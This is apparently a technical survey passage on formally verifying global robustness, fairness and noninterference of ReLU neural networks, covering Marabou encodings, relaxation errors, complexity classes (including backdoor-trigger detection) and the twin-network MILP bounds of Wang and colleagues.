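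Athavale and colleagues check the definition with Marabou, a complete verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Marabou has no constraint for "the classes differ", so they run a separate query for each class i. Each query searches for an allowed pair for which the first copy chooses i with confidence above κ, while the second copy gives another class a higher score than i. If no such pair exists for any class, the property holds.

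### Replacing softmax with straight lines

Marabou supports linear constraints, ReLUs, maxima and absolute values, but not the exponentials in softmax. Athavale and colleagues approximate softmax in two steps. First, they rewrite it with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

softmax(z)ᵢ = σ(zᵢ − L), where L is the logarithm of the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all j ≠ i.

Let M be the largest score among the other classes. The sum has n − 1 terms and none is larger than e^M, so L lies between M and M + ln(n − 1). This gives

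σ(zᵢ − M − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ σ(zᵢ − M).

The encoding uses the lower bound, which needs only a maximum and a sigmoid. To see how far it can be from the true value, write m = e^(M − zᵢ), which is at most 1 for the winning class. The gap between the two bounds is then

1/(1 + m) − 1/(1 + (n − 1)m).

It is largest at m = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

Second, they replace the sigmoid with 35 line segments that stay within 0.005 of it. The sigmoid curves upwards to the left of 0, so the correct segment there is the one with the largest value, and it curves downwards to the right of 0, where the correct segment is the one with the smallest value. Marabou can therefore use maxima and minima to select the segment. This step adds at most 0.01 to the error.

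Let b be the total error. Athavale and colleagues prove that if the approximated network is 2-safe for confidence κ − b, the real network is 2-safe for confidence κ. The proof requires the approximated confidence to be above 0.5, so κ must be at least 0.5 + b. This condition becomes more restrictive as the number of classes grows (the table leaves out the 0.01):

| Classes | Largest error from the first step | Smallest κ that the method can certify |
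|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | none |

The method therefore cannot certify a handwritten-digit classifier, which has ten outputs, at any threshold. Athavale and colleagues limit it to networks with two to five outputs.

### Results on four networks

They trained one network on each of four public datasets. The German Credit network rates loan applicants as good or bad risks, the Adult network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the Law School network predicts who will pass the bar exam, and the COMPAS network predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS has three output classes and the others have two. The networks are tiny, with at most 50 neurons each. No more than 15 of these were ReLUs, according to the same group's follow-up paper, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale,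 Teuber and colleagues, 2026).

The 2024 robustness experiments covered input distances from 0.001 to 1 and confidence thresholds κ from 0.5 to 0.9. Marabou proved the Adult, Law School and COMPAS networks robust for confidence above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per question. For German Credit, it found violating pairs at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large input distances.

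Binary search can find the least κ for which a network is 2-safe, because raising κ only removes pairs from consideration. The search starts at 0.5 and stops if the proof succeeds. Otherwise it tries 0.75, halfway to 1, and keeps halving the remaining interval until it has found the threshold to the nearest 0.05. For German Credit, it returned 0.75 after 45 seconds.

The fairness results were less favourable:

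| Network | Sensitive attribute | κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | violated | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | violated | 18 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | violated | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min |

For gender, the COMPAS network had violations at every confidence level. For ethnicity, the proof at 0.999 confidence took about 400 times as long as finding the violation at 0.99. A search can stop at the first violating pair, but a proof has to rule out all of them.

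Because of the softmax error, a reported violation may be false for a network with three outputs. Athavale and colleagues therefore ran the COMPAS network on the pair that Marabou had found for ethnicity, and its true confidence was 0.969. The network is unfair for thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, with the range between undecided. The pair represents two people of different ethnicity but otherwise similar data who receive different predictions, although the network is almost 97% confident about one of them.

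The method did not scale to larger networks. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues tested the old tool on a particle classifier from CERN with 80 ReLUs. It either reported false violations or found no answer within two hours. It ran out of memory on a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from sensor data.

### Is it acceptable to excuse unconfident answers?

Confidence-based 2-safety fits systems that pass low-confidence cases on to a person, because it then covers the decisions that the network makes alone. It is less convincing for a system that decides every case, because a sensitive attribute is most likely to tip the decision for applicants close to the decision boundary, whom the definition does not cover.

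A network that is never confident satisfies the definition vacuously. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. They leave the problem to research on calibration, which means making a network's confidence match how often it is right.

This reply understates the problem, because a network's confidence can change while its decisions stay the same. Suppose the example classifier takes inputs between −5 and 5, and we divide its scores by 10. It still chooses the same class for every input, but its confidence never exceeds 0.63, so it is now 2-safe for κ = 0.75 and every ε. A proof is therefore informative only if there is also evidence that the network's confidence often exceeds the threshold. The 2026 tool at least looks for one input where it does. It found one for every network tested except ACAS Xu, so the guarantees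 for ACAS Xu may be vacuous.

The follow-up also argues that the original definition can be too strict. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence and a slightly changed version as a cat with 60% confidence. The original definition counts this as a violation, even if the system rejects all answers below 80% confidence. The follow-up therefore proposes a symmetric definition, which requires agreement only if the network is confident about both inputs. In the one-input example with κ = 0.75, inputs classified confidently into different classes are at least 2.2 apart, so the classifier meets the symmetric definition for ε = 1.5. It violates the original one because it classifies x = 1.1 as A with confidence and x′ = −0.4 as B without confidence.

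For the activity-recognition network, with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9, the 2026 tool proved the symmetric property in 11 seconds but could not decide the original one within two hours. However, the symmetric version is suitable only if the system rejects unconfident answers. Even then, an attacker may be able to turn a confident correct answer into a rejection.

### How two copies lose precision on a single ReLU

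Apart from softmax, Marabou treats the two copies exactly, so its main problem is running time. Faster verifiers use relaxations, and these lose much more precision on two copies than on one. A single ReLU is enough to show this. Let

y = ReLU(x) and y′ = ReLU(x′), with x and x′ in [−1, 1] and |x − x′| ≤ 0.1.

The true maximum of y − y′ is 0.1, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. The inputs 1 and 0.9 reach this value.

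A verifier that computes a separate interval for each copy finds that y and y′ both lie between 0 and 1. It then derives the bound y − y′ ≤ 1, which is ten times too large. The restriction on x − x′ has no effect on this bound.

The triangle relaxation does better if the verifier solves one linear program that contains both copies and the link between the inputs. On [−1, 1], the triangle gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 for the first copy, and y′ ≥ 0 and y′ ≥ x′ for the second. Since x ≤ x′ + 0.1,

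y − y′ ≤ (x′ + 1.1)/2 − max(0, x′).

The right-hand side rises until x′ = 0 and falls afterwards, so its maximum is 0.55. The linear program reaches this value with x = 0.1, x′ = 0, y = 0.55 and y′ = 0, although the real ReLU returns 0.1 for x = 0.1.

Moving the inputs closer together hardly helps. For inputs at distance ε, the same calculation gives (1 + ε)/2, which is still 0.5 when ε = 0. The relaxation allows two identical copies to produce different outputs for the same input, because one copy can be at the top of the triangle while the other is at the bottom.

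Splitting on the sign of x removes the error. If x ≥ 0, then y = x and y′ ≥ x′, so y − y′ ≤ 0.1. If x ≤ 0, then y = 0 and y − y′ ≤ 0. But bounding y′ − y in the same way requires a split on x′ as well, and a large network has far too many neurons to split on every one.

The error also compounds with depth. If a second layer computes w = ReLU(2y − 1) and w′ = ReLU(2y′ − 1), the true difference between w and w′ is at most 0.2. Since 2y − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives w ≤ y, and it allows w′ = 0 whenever y′ ≤ 0.5. If the verifier had the constraint that y and y′ differ by at most 0.1, its bound on the difference between w and w′ would be 0.6, reached at y = 0.6 and y′ = 0.5. But for the inputs 0.6 and 0.5, the relaxed first layer also allows y = 0.8 and y′ = 0.5, so the first layer's error raises the bound to 0.8. In a real network, each neuron also adds up the errors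 of many neurons in the previous layer.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, give an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)).

For inputs in [−1, 1] that differ by at most 0.1 per coordinate, the outputs differ by at most 0.2. The linear program with two relaxed copies gives a bound of about 1.34, which is 6.7 times too large. Wang and colleagues report a factor of 10.9, but their interval includes a difference of −2.85, which is impossible because they bound both outputs between 0 and 1.44. For local robustness around the input (0, 0), the same relaxation gives a range only 1.15 times too wide, because the ReLUs' inputs stay between −0.15 and 0.15, which keeps the triangles small.

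In all of these examples, corresponding hidden neurons have nearly equal values, but the verifier lacks this information. The two-copy encoding links the copies only at the inputs and outputs, so it cannot express this. Wang and colleagues therefore add a variable for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron.

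## What each added execution costs

Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness, and the early Reluplex experiments already pointed to two reasons: it involves twice as many neurons and a much larger input domain. By 2026 the gap was still wide. According to Athavale and colleagues, local tools could handle thousands of neurons, while earlier global tools could handle tens. Other requirements are harder to verify because they mix "for all" with "there exists". These difficulties are largely independent, and only the mixing of quantifiers is known to lead to a harder class of problems.

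### More neurons

An activation pattern records which ReLUs in a network have a positive input. With n unstable neurons, one copy of the network has up to 2ⁿ patterns, and k copies have up to 2ᵏⁿ. For 30 unstable neurons, that is about 10⁹ patterns for one copy and 10¹⁸ for two. Banerjee and Singh note that MILP needs up to kn integer variables for k executions, and that solving time grows exponentially with that number. Checking one perturbation on 50 images, with 30 unstable neurons per execution, could need 1,500 such variables.

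Many of these patterns usually cannot occur. Suppose a network has one input and one hidden layer of 30 neurons, each switching on or off at a different point on the number line. The 30 points cut the line into 31 intervals, so only 31 patterns exist. Two independent inputs allow 31² = 961 pairs of patterns. If the inputs must be closer together than any two switching points, they lie in the same interval or in neighbouring ones, which leaves 31 + 2·30 = 91 pairs. A universal perturbation adds the same change to every input. If two inputs are fixed, only the change varies, and the two copies' 60 switching points allow at most 61 pairs.

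A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons in general position has as many activation patterns as the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to d. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, note that this is roughly mᵈ/d! when m is much larger than d. They prove a similar upper bound on the average number of patterns in deep networks with random weights. They also counted patterns along two-dimensional slices of the input space in networks trained on handwritten digits, and training barely changed the number. A second, independent input squares the count, so mᵈ becomes m²ᵈ.

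The saving disappears if the network has at least as many inputs as neurons, because the sum is then the full 2ᵐ. There is then a point where all m neurons have input zero, and arbitrarily small steps away from it lead to every pattern. If the domain contains such a point, linking the inputs rules out none of the 4ᵐ pairs of patterns, however close together the two inputs have to be.

Closely linked copies also cause numerical trouble. If the inputs of two corresponding neurons differ by at most 0.01, only a very small range of values makes one positive and the other negative. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* when they compared two networks with nearly equal weights. Splitting on both neurons in such a pair can double the work, and linear-program solvers are unreliable on very small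 regions. Their tool therefore repeats the check in exact arithmetic before it discards a case as impossible.

### A larger input region

Whether a neuron is unstable depends on the region under study. Take a neuron that receives

z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4.

At the input (0.8, 0.2), z is 1. If each coordinate may change by 0.05, z stays between 0.85 and 1.15, so the neuron is stable. Over all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, z ranges from −1.4 to 1.6, so the neuron is unstable.

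*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this effect on a smaller scale. Its method checks the neighbourhoods of several images together to save work, but a poor choice of images makes so many more neurons unstable that the joint check takes longer than separate ones.

Suppose that 10 of a network's 30 neurons are unstable near a given image and all 30 are unstable over the whole domain. Near the image, there are at most about 10³ activation patterns to check. Extending the check to the whole domain raises the limit to 10⁹, and adding the second copy of the network raises it to 10¹⁸. The first increase, a factor of 10⁶, comes from covering the whole domain, so a requirement on single executions would incur it too if it covered the same domain. A proof about one perturbation and 50 images largely avoids this increase because every execution stays near a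 known image.

### What co-NP means

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the effort to answer them grows with their length. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula such as

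(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

true. The choice itself proves a "yes". For a "no", nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every formula.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Two examples are "Is this formula false for every choice of values?" and "Does this network meet its requirement?", because a counterexample is a short proof of a "no" answer. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are thus the hardest in their class. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the complete problems of NP or co-NP.

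A counterexample consists of real numbers, which might need too many digits to serve as a short proof that the property fails. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, instead uses the activation pattern and the inequality that the output violates as the proof. With the sign of each ReLU's input fixed, a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a matching input exists. The pattern needs one bit per ReLU for one execution and two bits per ReLU for two, which is still short, so the question remains in co-NP.

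### A network as a formula

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) turns this into a general method using a logic called real addition. Formulas in this logic can add real variables, multiply them by fixed fractions, compare the results, and combine the comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", but they cannot multiply two variables.

This is enough to describe a ReLU network. The neuron y = ReLU(2x − 1), for example, becomes

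(2x − 1 ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (2x − 1 > 0 and y = 2x − 1).

Joining one such piece per neuron with "and" gives a formula G(x, y) that is true exactly when y lists the values of all neurons for the input x. Its length is proportional to the size of the network. For a network with a public input p and a secret input s, noninterference is then the statement

for all p, s, s′, y, y′: if G(p, s, y) and G(p, s′, y′), then y and y′ have the same outputs.

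The second copy adds a second G and more variables, but they all belong to the same "for all". Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists" determines the complexity of such statements. With a single "for all", the problem is in co-NP. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) reaches the same result for statements about any number of networks.

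The method requires the weights to be constants. Checking whether small errors in the stored weights could produce an unsafe output turns the weights into unknowns, which each neuron multiplies by other unknowns. Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This holds even if the permitted errors are tiny, and even for networks without ReLUs, for which the corresponding problem with fixed weights takes only polynomial time. The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do.

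The method also assumes exact arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) reports that rounding does not make verification easier. For requirements on the individual bits of rounded numbers, verification is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains both NP and co-NP.

### Noninterference is no harder than equivalence

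Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Wurm reduces noninterference to this question by defining two networks that both take three inputs:

N₁(p, s, s′) = N(p, s) and N₂(p, s, s′) = N(p, s′).

Noninterference can be written as the equivalence of two networks, N₁(x, s, s′) = N(x, s) and N₂(x, s, s′) = N(x, s′). Each is a copy of N that ignores one of its inputs. They are equivalent exactly when replacing s by s′ never changes the output of N, which is the definition of noninterference. Any tool that decides equivalence can therefore decide noninterference without modification.

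To show that noninterference is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, Wurm builds a network that is constant exactly when a given formula is unsatisfiable. Each variable a of the formula becomes an input z. Two small groups of ReLUs compute

- for "a": 2(z − ½), cut off below 0 and above 1;
- for "not a": 2(½ − z), cut off in the same way.

At z = 1 these are 1 and 0, and at z = 0 they are 0 and 1. For each bracket of the formula, the network adds the values of its parts and caps the sum at 1, so a true bracket counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Let M be the total over all m brackets. The output is ReLU(M − (m − 1)), which is 1 if every bracket is true and 0 otherwise.

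For example, the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) is true for a = 1 and b = 0, where M = 2 and the output is 1. At the input (½, ½), all the parts are 0, so M = 0 and the output is 0. These two inputs prove that the network is not constant. Adding the brackets (a or not b) and (not a or b) makes the formula unsatisfiable. Each choice of true and false now violates exactly one of the four brackets, so M = 3 and the output is always 0.

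The construction still works when inputs take values other than 0 and 1. If each input is rounded to 1 when it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise, any bracket that is false for the rounded values also gets 0 from the original values. M therefore never exceeds the number of brackets that are true after rounding.

If all inputs are secret, noninterference means that the network is constant. A verifier for noninterference could therefore decide whether any formula is unsatisfiable, which is a co-NP-complete problem. Verifying noninterference is thus also co-NP-complete.

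### The same class, with a larger exponent

Most of the two-execution requirements in this field are co-NP-complete to verify. Wurm shows this for monotonicity and for a form of fairness in which changing a protected attribute must not change the decision. Teuber and colleagues prove that the problem is still co-NP-complete with a tolerance, when the question is whether the outputs of two networks always differ by less than a given amount.

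The proof for global robustness in Wurm's 2024 paper allows the two inputs to be any distance apart, but in practice the pairs of interest are close together. The proof's network is much like the one above, where the two decisive inputs, a satisfying choice and the point with ½ everywhere, differ by only ½ per coordinate. Rescaling the inputs can bring these two arbitrarily close, so the problem is just as hard for any fixed ε.

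Verifying a single execution is also co-NP-complete, the counterpart of reachability's NP-completeness. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original NP-completeness proof and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks only four neurons wide.

Adding a second execution does not put the problem in a harder complexity class, because any question about two executions translates in polynomial time into a question about one execution of some other network. But complexity classes do not distinguish 2ⁿ from 2²ⁿ, so verification may still become much slower. A verifier that needs 1,000 subproblems for one execution may need a million for two and a billion for three. With two executions, the proof of a violation is twice as long, but the number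 of candidates to search is squared.

### When "for all" meets "there exists"

Bollig gives two statements about a network that look equally simple. One is that different inputs always get different outputs:

for all x, x′: if N(x) = N(x′), then x = x′.

It concerns two executions but uses only "for all", so it is in co-NP. The other is that the network can produce every output:

for all y there exists x: N(x) = y.

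The property that every output y is produced by some input concerns a single execution of N, but it alternates between universal and existential quantifiers. Refuting it requires identifying an output y and proving that no input produces it, which is itself a hard problem.

Such questions belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level consists of NP and co-NP. The second level's standard problem is to decide whether some of a formula's true-or-false variables can be set so that the formula is true for all values of the others. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) defines the level as the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in one step. Researchers believe this level is strictly harder than the first, but nobody has proved it.

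Backdoor detection is Wurm's main example. An attacker who supplies training data can teach an image classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a certain small patch appears in the picture. Such a patch is called a trigger. The defender wants to know:

is there a patch such that every image with this patch gets class j?

Wurm proves that this is complete for the second level if each pixel of the patch comes from a finite list of values. The proof reuses the total M. The patch contains the inputs for some of the formula's variables, and the rest of the image contains the inputs for the others. The network gives M as the score of one class and the constant m − ½ as the score of class j. If the formula can still be made true once the patch is fixed, some image with that patch reaches M = m, and the network assigns it the other class. Otherwise, M is at most m − 1 for every image with that patch,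 and the network always chooses class j. Finding a trigger therefore means finding values for the patch's variables that make the formula false whatever values the other variables take.

Therefore, no method can reliably detect triggers with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier, unless that many calls are enough to solve every problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. One can try every patch, but even a patch of nine grey pixels with 256 levels each has about 5·10²¹ versions.

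Deciding whether one universal perturbation fools the network on all 50 given images is in NP, because the verifier can write one condition for each image and join them with "and", which leaves a single "there exists". Proving that no such perturbation exists is in co-NP. The problem moves to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy only when the perturbation has to work on an infinite set of images.

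The proof for triggers fails if pixels can take any real value. An attacker could then set an input to ½, where both "a" and "not a" count as 0. For the formula (a or not a), which is always true, this gives M = 0 and makes class j win, although setting the input to 0 or 1 would not. It is unknown whether the real-valued problem is as hard as the finite one. Wurm suggests that the difference may explain why detection tools that search over continuous values often report triggers that nobody planted. This guess is based on an artificial formula and has not been tested on trained networks.

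Several other questions in the paper have the same structure:

| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Are all inputs that produce an output in a given region close together? | for all x, x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Can some small change alter the class of every input, with a different change for each? | for all x, there exists a change | second level at most |
| Does every output for group A lie within δ of some output for group B, and vice versa? | for all x, there exists x′ | second level at most, completeness conjectured |
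| Can a smaller or equally large network match N on normal inputs but lose its hidden ownership mark? | there exists a network, for all x | second level at most, for weights of limited length |

### Does approximate noninterference cost a level?

Exact noninterference is too strict for most trained networks, because even a tiny influence of the secret violates it. Wurm argues that users want the output not to depend *appreciably* on the secret, and that this requirement "sits a level higher". Wurm calls the requirement output indistinguishability, and it is the comparison of groups in the third row of the table. The claim that it sits a level higher is plausible for this version, but only the upper bound has been proved.

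There is a more direct way to allow a tolerance:

for all p, s, s′: |N(p, s) − N(p, s′)| ≤ δ.

This property is still a single "for all" over two copies of the network, so Wurm's method places it in co-NP. The hard network above outputs both 0 and 1 if the formula is satisfiable and only 0 otherwise. A verifier for δ = ½ could tell these cases apart, so the problem is also co-NP-complete. Approximate noninterference in this sense therefore stays at the same level of the polynomial hierarchy.

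It also seems to answer a question Wurm leaves open: whether a useful requirement on the first level exists between exact noninterference and output indistinguishability. Exact noninterference implies the pairwise bound. The pairwise bound implies output indistinguishability for two groups that differ only in the secret, because each (p, s) in one group has a partner (p, s′) in the other whose output is at most δ away.

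The reverse is false. Let N(p, s) = |p − s|, where p lies between 0 and 1 and s is either 0 or 1. The output is p when s = 0 and 1 − p when s = 1, so both groups can produce every output from 0 to 1, and the distance between their output sets is zero. But when p = 0 the output equals s, so anyone who knows p can tell the secret from the output. Wurm writes that a small distance between the sets protects against any adversary who sees only the output. Even this claim is doubtful, because the comparison ignores how often each output occurs. If p is usually close to 0, an output near 1 almost certainly means that s = 1.

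## Encoding the difference between two copies in integer programming

Because exact verification takes so much computation, methods for larger networks usually compute only an upper bound on the output change, which may be too high. In 2022, Wang and colleagues showed how to keep this bound fairly close to the true maximum. They look for the smallest output tolerance δ for which a network is globally robust at a given input distance ε, rather than checking a δ chosen in advance.

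### The exact program

MILP can answer this question exactly for small networks. Let x and x′ be the two inputs. For each hidden neuron, let z and z′ be the weighted sums it receives in the two copies, and y = ReLU(z) and y′ = ReLU(z′) its outputs. (Wang and colleagues use y for the sum and x for the output.) The program is

maximise N_ℓ(x′) − N_ℓ(x)

subject to these constraints:

- Both inputs lie in the domain Ω, and −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate i.
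- In each copy, z is the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, with the same weights and constants in both copies.
- For each unstable neuron, the four inequalities of the big-M encoding hold in both copies, with a binary variable a in one and a separate binary variable a′ in the other.

The maximum is the smallest valid δ, and the solver also returns a pair of inputs that reaches it. As in the two-copy search, swapping the inputs covers changes in the other direction.

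### A variable for every difference

The interleaved encoding adds two difference variables for each hidden neuron, Δz = z′ − z and Δy = y′ − y. Weighted sums are easy to handle, because the constants cancel: Δz is the same weighted sum of the previous layer's differences. For the ReLU, substituting z′ = z + Δz gives

Δy = ReLU(z + Δz) − ReLU(z).

The new variables are redundant in the exact program. They help when a verifier relaxes the program, because it can relax this relation directly instead of relaxing each copy's ReLU separately.

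Suppose z = 0.3. When Δz ≥ −0.3, both copies are on the rising part of the ReLU, so Δy = Δz. When Δz is lower, the second copy outputs 0, so Δy = −0.3. If z = −0.3 instead, Δy is 0 for Δz up to 0.3 and Δz − 0.3 above that.

In both cases, Δy lies between 0 and Δz, so a ReLU can shrink or remove a difference but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign. On a plot of Δy against Δz, the graphs for all values of z together fill the area between the horizontal axis and the diagonal Δy = Δz. This area is shaped like a bow tie, with two wedges that meet at the origin.

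Linear inequalities cannot describe a bow tie exactly, because it is not convex. Suppose Δz lies between l and u, where l ≤ 0 ≤ u. The smallest convex region around this part of the bow tie has the corners (l, l), (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u). Its two slanted edges give the bounds that Wang and colleagues use:

l·(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u·(Δz − l)/(u − l).

For a single ReLU whose inputs are at most 0.1 apart, l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, and the bounds become

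(Δz − 0.1)/2 ≤ Δy ≤ (Δz + 0.1)/2.

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.1, at Δz = 0.1. This is the exact answer, whereas relaxing the two copies separately gave 0.55.

The region still contains some error at Δz = 0, where the bounds allow any Δy from −0.05 to 0.05 although equal inputs always produce equal outputs. This error shrinks in proportion to ε because the size of the bow tie depends only on how far apart the two copies can be. The error of two separate triangles depends instead on how widely z varies over the whole domain, so the bow tie is much better suited to global robustness.

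The bounds on Δy ignore the value of z. For example, if z and z′ are both certain to be negative, Δy must be 0. Fukuda and colleagues describe a later tool that uses such facts to tighten the bounds.

### A two-layer example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the encoding with the small network used earlier to show the weakness of two relaxed copies:

z₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂, z₂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂, z₃ = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(z₃).

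As before, each input lies between −1 and 1 and may change by at most 0.1. The exact bound on the output difference is ±0.2. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) raises the output from 0.5 to 0.7.

A verifier can simplify the problem by decomposing it. It computes ranges for the hidden neurons' outputs y₁ and y₂, then treats the output layer as a separate problem that contains only these ranges. Without difference variables, this separate problem only constrains y₁ and y₂ to lie between 0 and 1.5 in each copy. The output can then be 0 in one copy and 1.5 in the other, so the bound on the difference is ±1.5, which is 7.5 times too large.

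With difference variables, the verifier also bounds Δz₁ and Δz₂ between −0.15 and 0.15, and therefore Δy₁ and Δy₂ as well. Since Δz₃ = Δy₁ − Δy₂, the bound on the output difference is ±0.3. This bound is still loose because the problem is split, and the part for the output layer no longer contains x₂. Δy₁ can reach 0.15 only if x₂ rises by 0.1, and Δy₂ can reach −0.15 only if x₂ falls by 0.1, but the output layer's problem allows both at once.

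The alternative is to keep the whole network in one linear program and relax every ReLU. The bounds on Δy then give

Δz₃ ≤ (Δz₁ + 0.15)/2 − (Δz₂ − 0.15)/2 = (1.5Δx₁ − 0.5Δx₂)/2 + 0.15 ≤ 0.25.

This program does not allow x₂ to rise and fall at the same time, but relaxing the ReLUs loosens its bound. For the last ReLU, Wang and colleagues use the range from −0.3 to 0.3 for Δz₃, which gives an output difference of at most (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275. Because the linear program has already shown that Δz₃ is at most 0.25, one can narrow this range to ±0.25 before relaxing the last ReLU, which lowers the final bound to 0.25.

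### A sliding window of layers

Solving a linear program for the whole network becomes slow when the verifier has to do it for thousands of neurons, and pure decomposition discards too much information. The full algorithm of Wang and colleagues combines the two approaches using a window of W layers.

The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time, from first to last. For each neuron, it takes a window made up of that neuron and the layers just before it, W layers in total. It computes ranges for the neuron's z and Δz, and then for its y and Δy. The only information it uses from before the window is the ranges it has already computed for the layer where the window starts.

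A window size of W = 1 gives pure decomposition. If W equals the number of layers, every program extends back to the network's inputs. A larger window preserves more of the connections between neurons but makes each program bigger.

Within a window, the algorithm relaxes most ReLUs but uses binary variables to keep a chosen number r of them exact. It scores each relaxation by the largest vertical gap between its upper and lower bounds, and keeps the neurons with the highest scores exact. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, this gap is −l·u/(u − l). For the difference relation, it is the larger of −l and u, where l and u now bound Δz.

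The solving time can therefore grow exponentially only with r, and the number of programs grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Each step is sound, so the final bound on the output change can be too high but never too low.

### Results on eight networks

Wang and colleagues compared their algorithm with the exact MILP and with Reluplex on five networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars. The inputs could change by at most 0.001. The window covered two layers, and half of the neurons kept their exact encoding.

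| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Interleaved encoding | True largest output change | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

For the four networks with a known exact answer, the proved bound was about 13 to 40% too high. The exact MILP was the fastest method up to 16 neurons, but its running time rose from just over a minute at 32 neurons to more than a day at 64.

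The other three networks classify handwritten digits and have 1,416, 3,872 and 5,824 hidden neurons. Each pixel could change by 2/255. With a window of three layers and 30 exact neurons per layer, the proofs took between 3.3 and 4.8 hours on a four-core computer.

Exact answers are not available for networks of this size, so Wang and colleagues attacked the networks, using gradients to search for the change to each image in the dataset that alters the output most. The true maximum lies between the largest output change they found and the proved bound. For the largest network, they report two of the ten class scores. The attack changed these by 0.519 and 0.407, and the proved bounds were 1.521 and 1.175, a little under three times as large. For the two smaller networks, the bounds were less than twice the attack's results. Some of the gap may arise because the attack started only from images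 in the dataset, whereas the proof covers the whole input domain.

Such bounds also guarantee that if one of the two classes scores more than 1.521 + 1.175 = 2.696 above the other, no permitted change to any image can reverse their order. This guarantee is useful only if the network's scores are often this far apart.

In a later version, Wang and colleagues replaced the MILP solver with bound propagation on a graphics processor. The new version handled each of the three digit-recognition networks within 3 hours and narrowed the gap between the proven bounds and those found by attack by 9 to 60%.

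### A car that follows another car

Global robustness is particularly useful for systems that will encounter unseen inputs. A car could in principle verify local robustness around every new camera image, but this takes too long while driving and cannot cover images the camera will record a few seconds later. A global bound needs to be computed only once, before the car drives.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated cruise-control system. A camera takes 24 × 48-pixel colour images, and a five-layer network trained on 100,000 images estimates the distance to the car in front. Every tenth of a second, a controller uses this estimate and the car's own speed to set the acceleration. In the simulator's units, the distance must stay between 0.5 and 1.9 and the speed between 0.1 and 0.7, while the speed of the car in front varies between 0.2 and 0.6.

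A separate analysis of the controller showed that the car always stays safe if the error in the estimated distance is at most 0.14. This error has two parts. The network may be wrong about an undisturbed image, and a disturbance of the image may then change its answer. On the images in the dataset, the network was never wrong by more than 0.0730. For disturbances of up to 2/255 per pixel, the algorithm proved that the answer changes by at most 0.0568. The total is

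0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298,

which is below the limit of 0.14.

Only the second number is proved. The first was measured on data, so a new undisturbed image could produce a larger error. If that error exceeded 0.0832, only 14% above the largest measured error, the argument would no longer guarantee safety. Proving the first number would require a mathematical definition of the correct distance for every possible image. The analysis also assumes that the car knows its own speed exactly, and it uses simulations to estimate the inaccuracy of the model of the car's motion.

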